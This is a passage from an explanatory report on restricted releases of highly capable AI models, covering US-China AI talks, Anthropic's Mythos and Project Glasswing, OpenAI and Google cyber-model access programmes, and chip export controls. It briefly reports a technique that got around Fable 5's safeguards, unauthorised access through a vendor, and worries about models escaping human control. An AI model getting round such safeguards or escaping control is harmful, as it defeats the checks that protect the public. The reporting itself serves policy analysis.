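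China's account had one line on AI, which called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" but did not mention military decisions. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called Bessent's version the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. None of the announced terms limits what either country may build or provides for inspections. At the Security Council in September, Amodei had asked for much more, starting with small agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's promises and a global alert system.

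Nuclear diplomacy also started small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Both already had large arsenals, so neither could hope to keep the other from getting the bomb. In AI, by contrast, the United States still hopes to hold China back. Bessent said in the same November interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

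This makes it hard for China to treat safety as a separate subject. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned before the talks that they could become another attempt at containment. Pakistan made a similar complaint at the Security Council, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

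China's government nevertheless has its own reason to fear losing control of AI, since a system that escaped could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), but in September it added loss of control to its national AI safety framework. DeepSeek has paid an outside evaluator to test whether one of its models could escape human control. China and the United States may therefore find it easier to agree on a limit that binds them both than on a list of countries barred from having the technology, especially if China expects to be on the list.

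## Restricted AI releases in practice

While governments discussed common limits, AI companies had already begun to decide for themselves which models were too dangerous to release. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a much smaller version first, then progressively larger ones. When it published the full weights that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had released their own copy, which took about $50,000 of computing power to train.

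Sceptics still cite GPT-2 when a company says its model is too dangerous to release. The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but it did little harm, and it is poor evidence about whether a far more capable model is dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of both systems have fixed these flaws.

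Software has always had flaws, and attackers exploit only about 5–6% of those discovered, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The more worrying change was how well Mythos could turn a flaw into a working attack. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* notes that the model produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in Firefox, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

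The same essay points out gaps in the evidence. Anthropic did not publish how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published findings with smaller models that anyone could use. Reproducing a known finding is easier than making it first, so Aisle's result doesn't show that the smaller models were as dangerous. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and judged its hacking ability a "step up" from that of other frontier models.

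Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to fix their own systems and open-source programs before attackers had anything similar, and Anthropic offered them free use worth up to $100 million. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

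Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and kept using it. Just Security says that at least one group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. As far as anyone has reported, the unauthorized users did not take the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

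### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic chose the recipients, and in April its main criterion was whether an organisation maintained software that many others relied on. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more specific criterion for this group, which is that a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

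This is a sensible way to do the most good with a few places, because when a company fixes an operating system, every hospital that uses it benefits. The criterion works badly for a hospital that depends on unusual software of its own, because no single hospital serves 100 million people. Schneier on Security makes a related point about industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks. Mythos Preview was probably less capable with their software, but an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for that, so the defenders needed specialists too. The essay argues for giving access to academic researchers and experts in these fields.

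Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are also large investors in Anthropic. Both would have been strong candidates anyway because they run so much of the world's software, but outsiders could not check how much the relationship affected their selection. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

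Most foreign governments had to wait for access. Just Security reported that European allies questioned why a private American company was making decisions so important to their national security. The June expansion helped somewhat. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access. Chinese and Russian companies did not, although Chinese hospitals and power stations would be as exposed as those elsewhere once criminals had similar models.

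Organisations had no formal way to challenge a decision. They spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access while the company was still working on a programme with standard rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

In April, urgency was a reasonable excuse for deciding alone, because setting up an independent body would have left known flaws unrepaired for longer. That excuse weakens as temporary arrangements become permanent.

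### The export ban in June

The US government also wanted to influence which organisations got access. Just Security reported that the Trump administration was resisting a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic later added about 150 in consultation with officials.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 for selected Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had classifiers that sent risky requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Three days later, a government letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both versions down for everyone.

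Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests about ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had already approved the return of Mythos 5, but only for a set of American organisations.

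Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic's tests were right, though, the ban did little to keep dangerous knowledge from foreigners, because they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in saying so. It also reports that the government's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

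Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An organisation that failed to get into Glasswing could have made a similar complaint about Anthropic. But Anthropic could at least examine the evidence against its model, change the safeguards and negotiate with officials.

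### Who may use Mythos now

By December 2026 there was a formal application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards, including Mythos 5.2:

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
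| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply by proving who they are and describing their work. Testing firms need evidence such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Life scientists have a separate programme. This is much more open than a private list of about 50 organisations.

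Mythos has also become cheaper. After Glasswing members used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million units of text sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million units it generated. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, about a third as much.

The most dangerous level is even harder to enter. Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government, so a European power company seeking access has to satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign state. Existing Glasswing members move to this level. Anyone who fails to qualify for a level can apply again after seven days, but the rules provide no appeal outside Anthropic. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies.

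People who don't qualify can still benefit from the model indirectly. In August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, and began working with security firms to build it into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these users receive a suggested repair or a security alert but cannot tell the model to write an attack. This is a good way to widen access because a hospital usually needs the repair more than the model, but it doesn't make the hospital less dependent on Anthropic.

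### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also withheld GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public a week after the Mythos announcement, and by June it was vetting researchers and organisations for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Axios pointed out that selective access let both companies make money from dangerous tools while keeping them from attackers. A company may therefore profit from deciding who is trustworthy, though this doesn't disprove the danger.

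Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, according to Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). It serves governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, background checks are required, and organisations may give access only to their own security teams and must track its use. Defenders apply through Google's cloud business, so they have to become customers first.

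On 28 October, Google gave its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cyber defenders and said that everyone else would get it as soon as possible. It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Defenders therefore had a 13-day head start, compared with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

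A security team can scan a lot of code in 13 days but probably can't fix much of it, since fixes typically take more than three months. Google may have had good reason to think its public safeguards would be enough, in which case the head start mattered less, but if they weren't enough, 13 days was far too short.

All these companies treat their strongest models as too dangerous to give unvetted users without restrictions, but not too dangerous to have themselves. This is consistent if the main danger is misuse by customers, but restricting customers' access offers little protection against a careless developer or a model escaping during testing.

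### Two predictions

In April 2026 one forum writer predicted that the public would probably never again have access to the best model of the day. The leading developers all seemed to agree that sufficiently capable models needed strict controls, so the writer expected each new best model to go to a select few. The writer thought the public would eventually get a model as strong as Mythos Preview, but that the companies would have something better by then.

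For most kinds of work, this prediction proved wrong within months. On 9 June, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 was the first model of its class to reach the public. The prediction briefly looked better in the autumn, when Gemini 4 Carbon topped an AI ranking while only cyber defenders could use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, but Google then released it. Fable 5.2, which is also available to the public, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's and Google's leading public models on most tests. On one test of scientific research, it scored 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

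The prediction was right about hacking and some kinds of biology, where safeguards deliberately limit what Fable can do. Companies may also use stronger models internally that the public can't access, and outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead those models are. But the public did not lose access to the best models altogether. The danger came from particular uses, so developers found they could block those uses and sell the same model for others, which they had a strong commercial reason to do.

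Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some of them might release such models without safeguards.

At least one rival seems to have been faster. By September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. SC Media reported that this was better than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Finding flaws is only part of what made Mythos Preview alarming, so Google's model may not have been as good at attacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later scored 61% on a test of longer cyberattacks, close to the 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, but the two companies used different tasks.

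Anthropic's estimate was therefore probably too long for its closest competitors, but it is too early to tell whether it was right for the "many" companies Anthropic had in mind. Google and OpenAI both vetted the users of their cyber models, so criminals did not immediately get an unguarded model when the two companies caught up, as they would from the release of an open model with the same ability.

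### How long restriction lasts

At the usual lags, open models would have matched Mythos Preview on task length by mid-August (4.4 months) and on security tests by early December (eight months). Security tests are more relevant here, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in hacking, so open models may take longer than usual to catch up.

At the usual pace, a flaw that a Glasswing partner found on the first day would have had a patch by early August, but many machines would have stayed exposed into 2027. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for an already disclosed Windows flaw.

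Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Funding maintainers and speeding up updates may now help more than giving more companies access.

Restricting access to a model might also slow competitors whose own models would otherwise make the restriction ineffective. Just Security notes that Chinese developers have caught up partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers can't do this without access to the other model. A public version makes distillation easier again, but if it refuses to write attacks, competitors get few examples of attacks to train on.

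The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers more directly since October 2022 by restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips. Some evidence suggests the restrictions hurt those developers. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But later that year DeepSeek trained a highly capable model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. That range is too wide for anyone to be confident how well the controls work.

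American chip controls probably do more to limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve than to keep any particular ability out of China. The controls might lengthen the gap between open and closed models, but a gap of months is still short. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the controls can't stop people in other countries from running it on chips they already have.

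In November 2026, The Record covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

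The chairs' first recommendation would protect some important users but would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models. The second could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but new American models good enough to compete might also give attackers better tools. Developers could try to leave dangerous abilities out before publishing the weights, but Esvelt's experiment with retraining an open model is a reason to doubt that those abilities would stay out.
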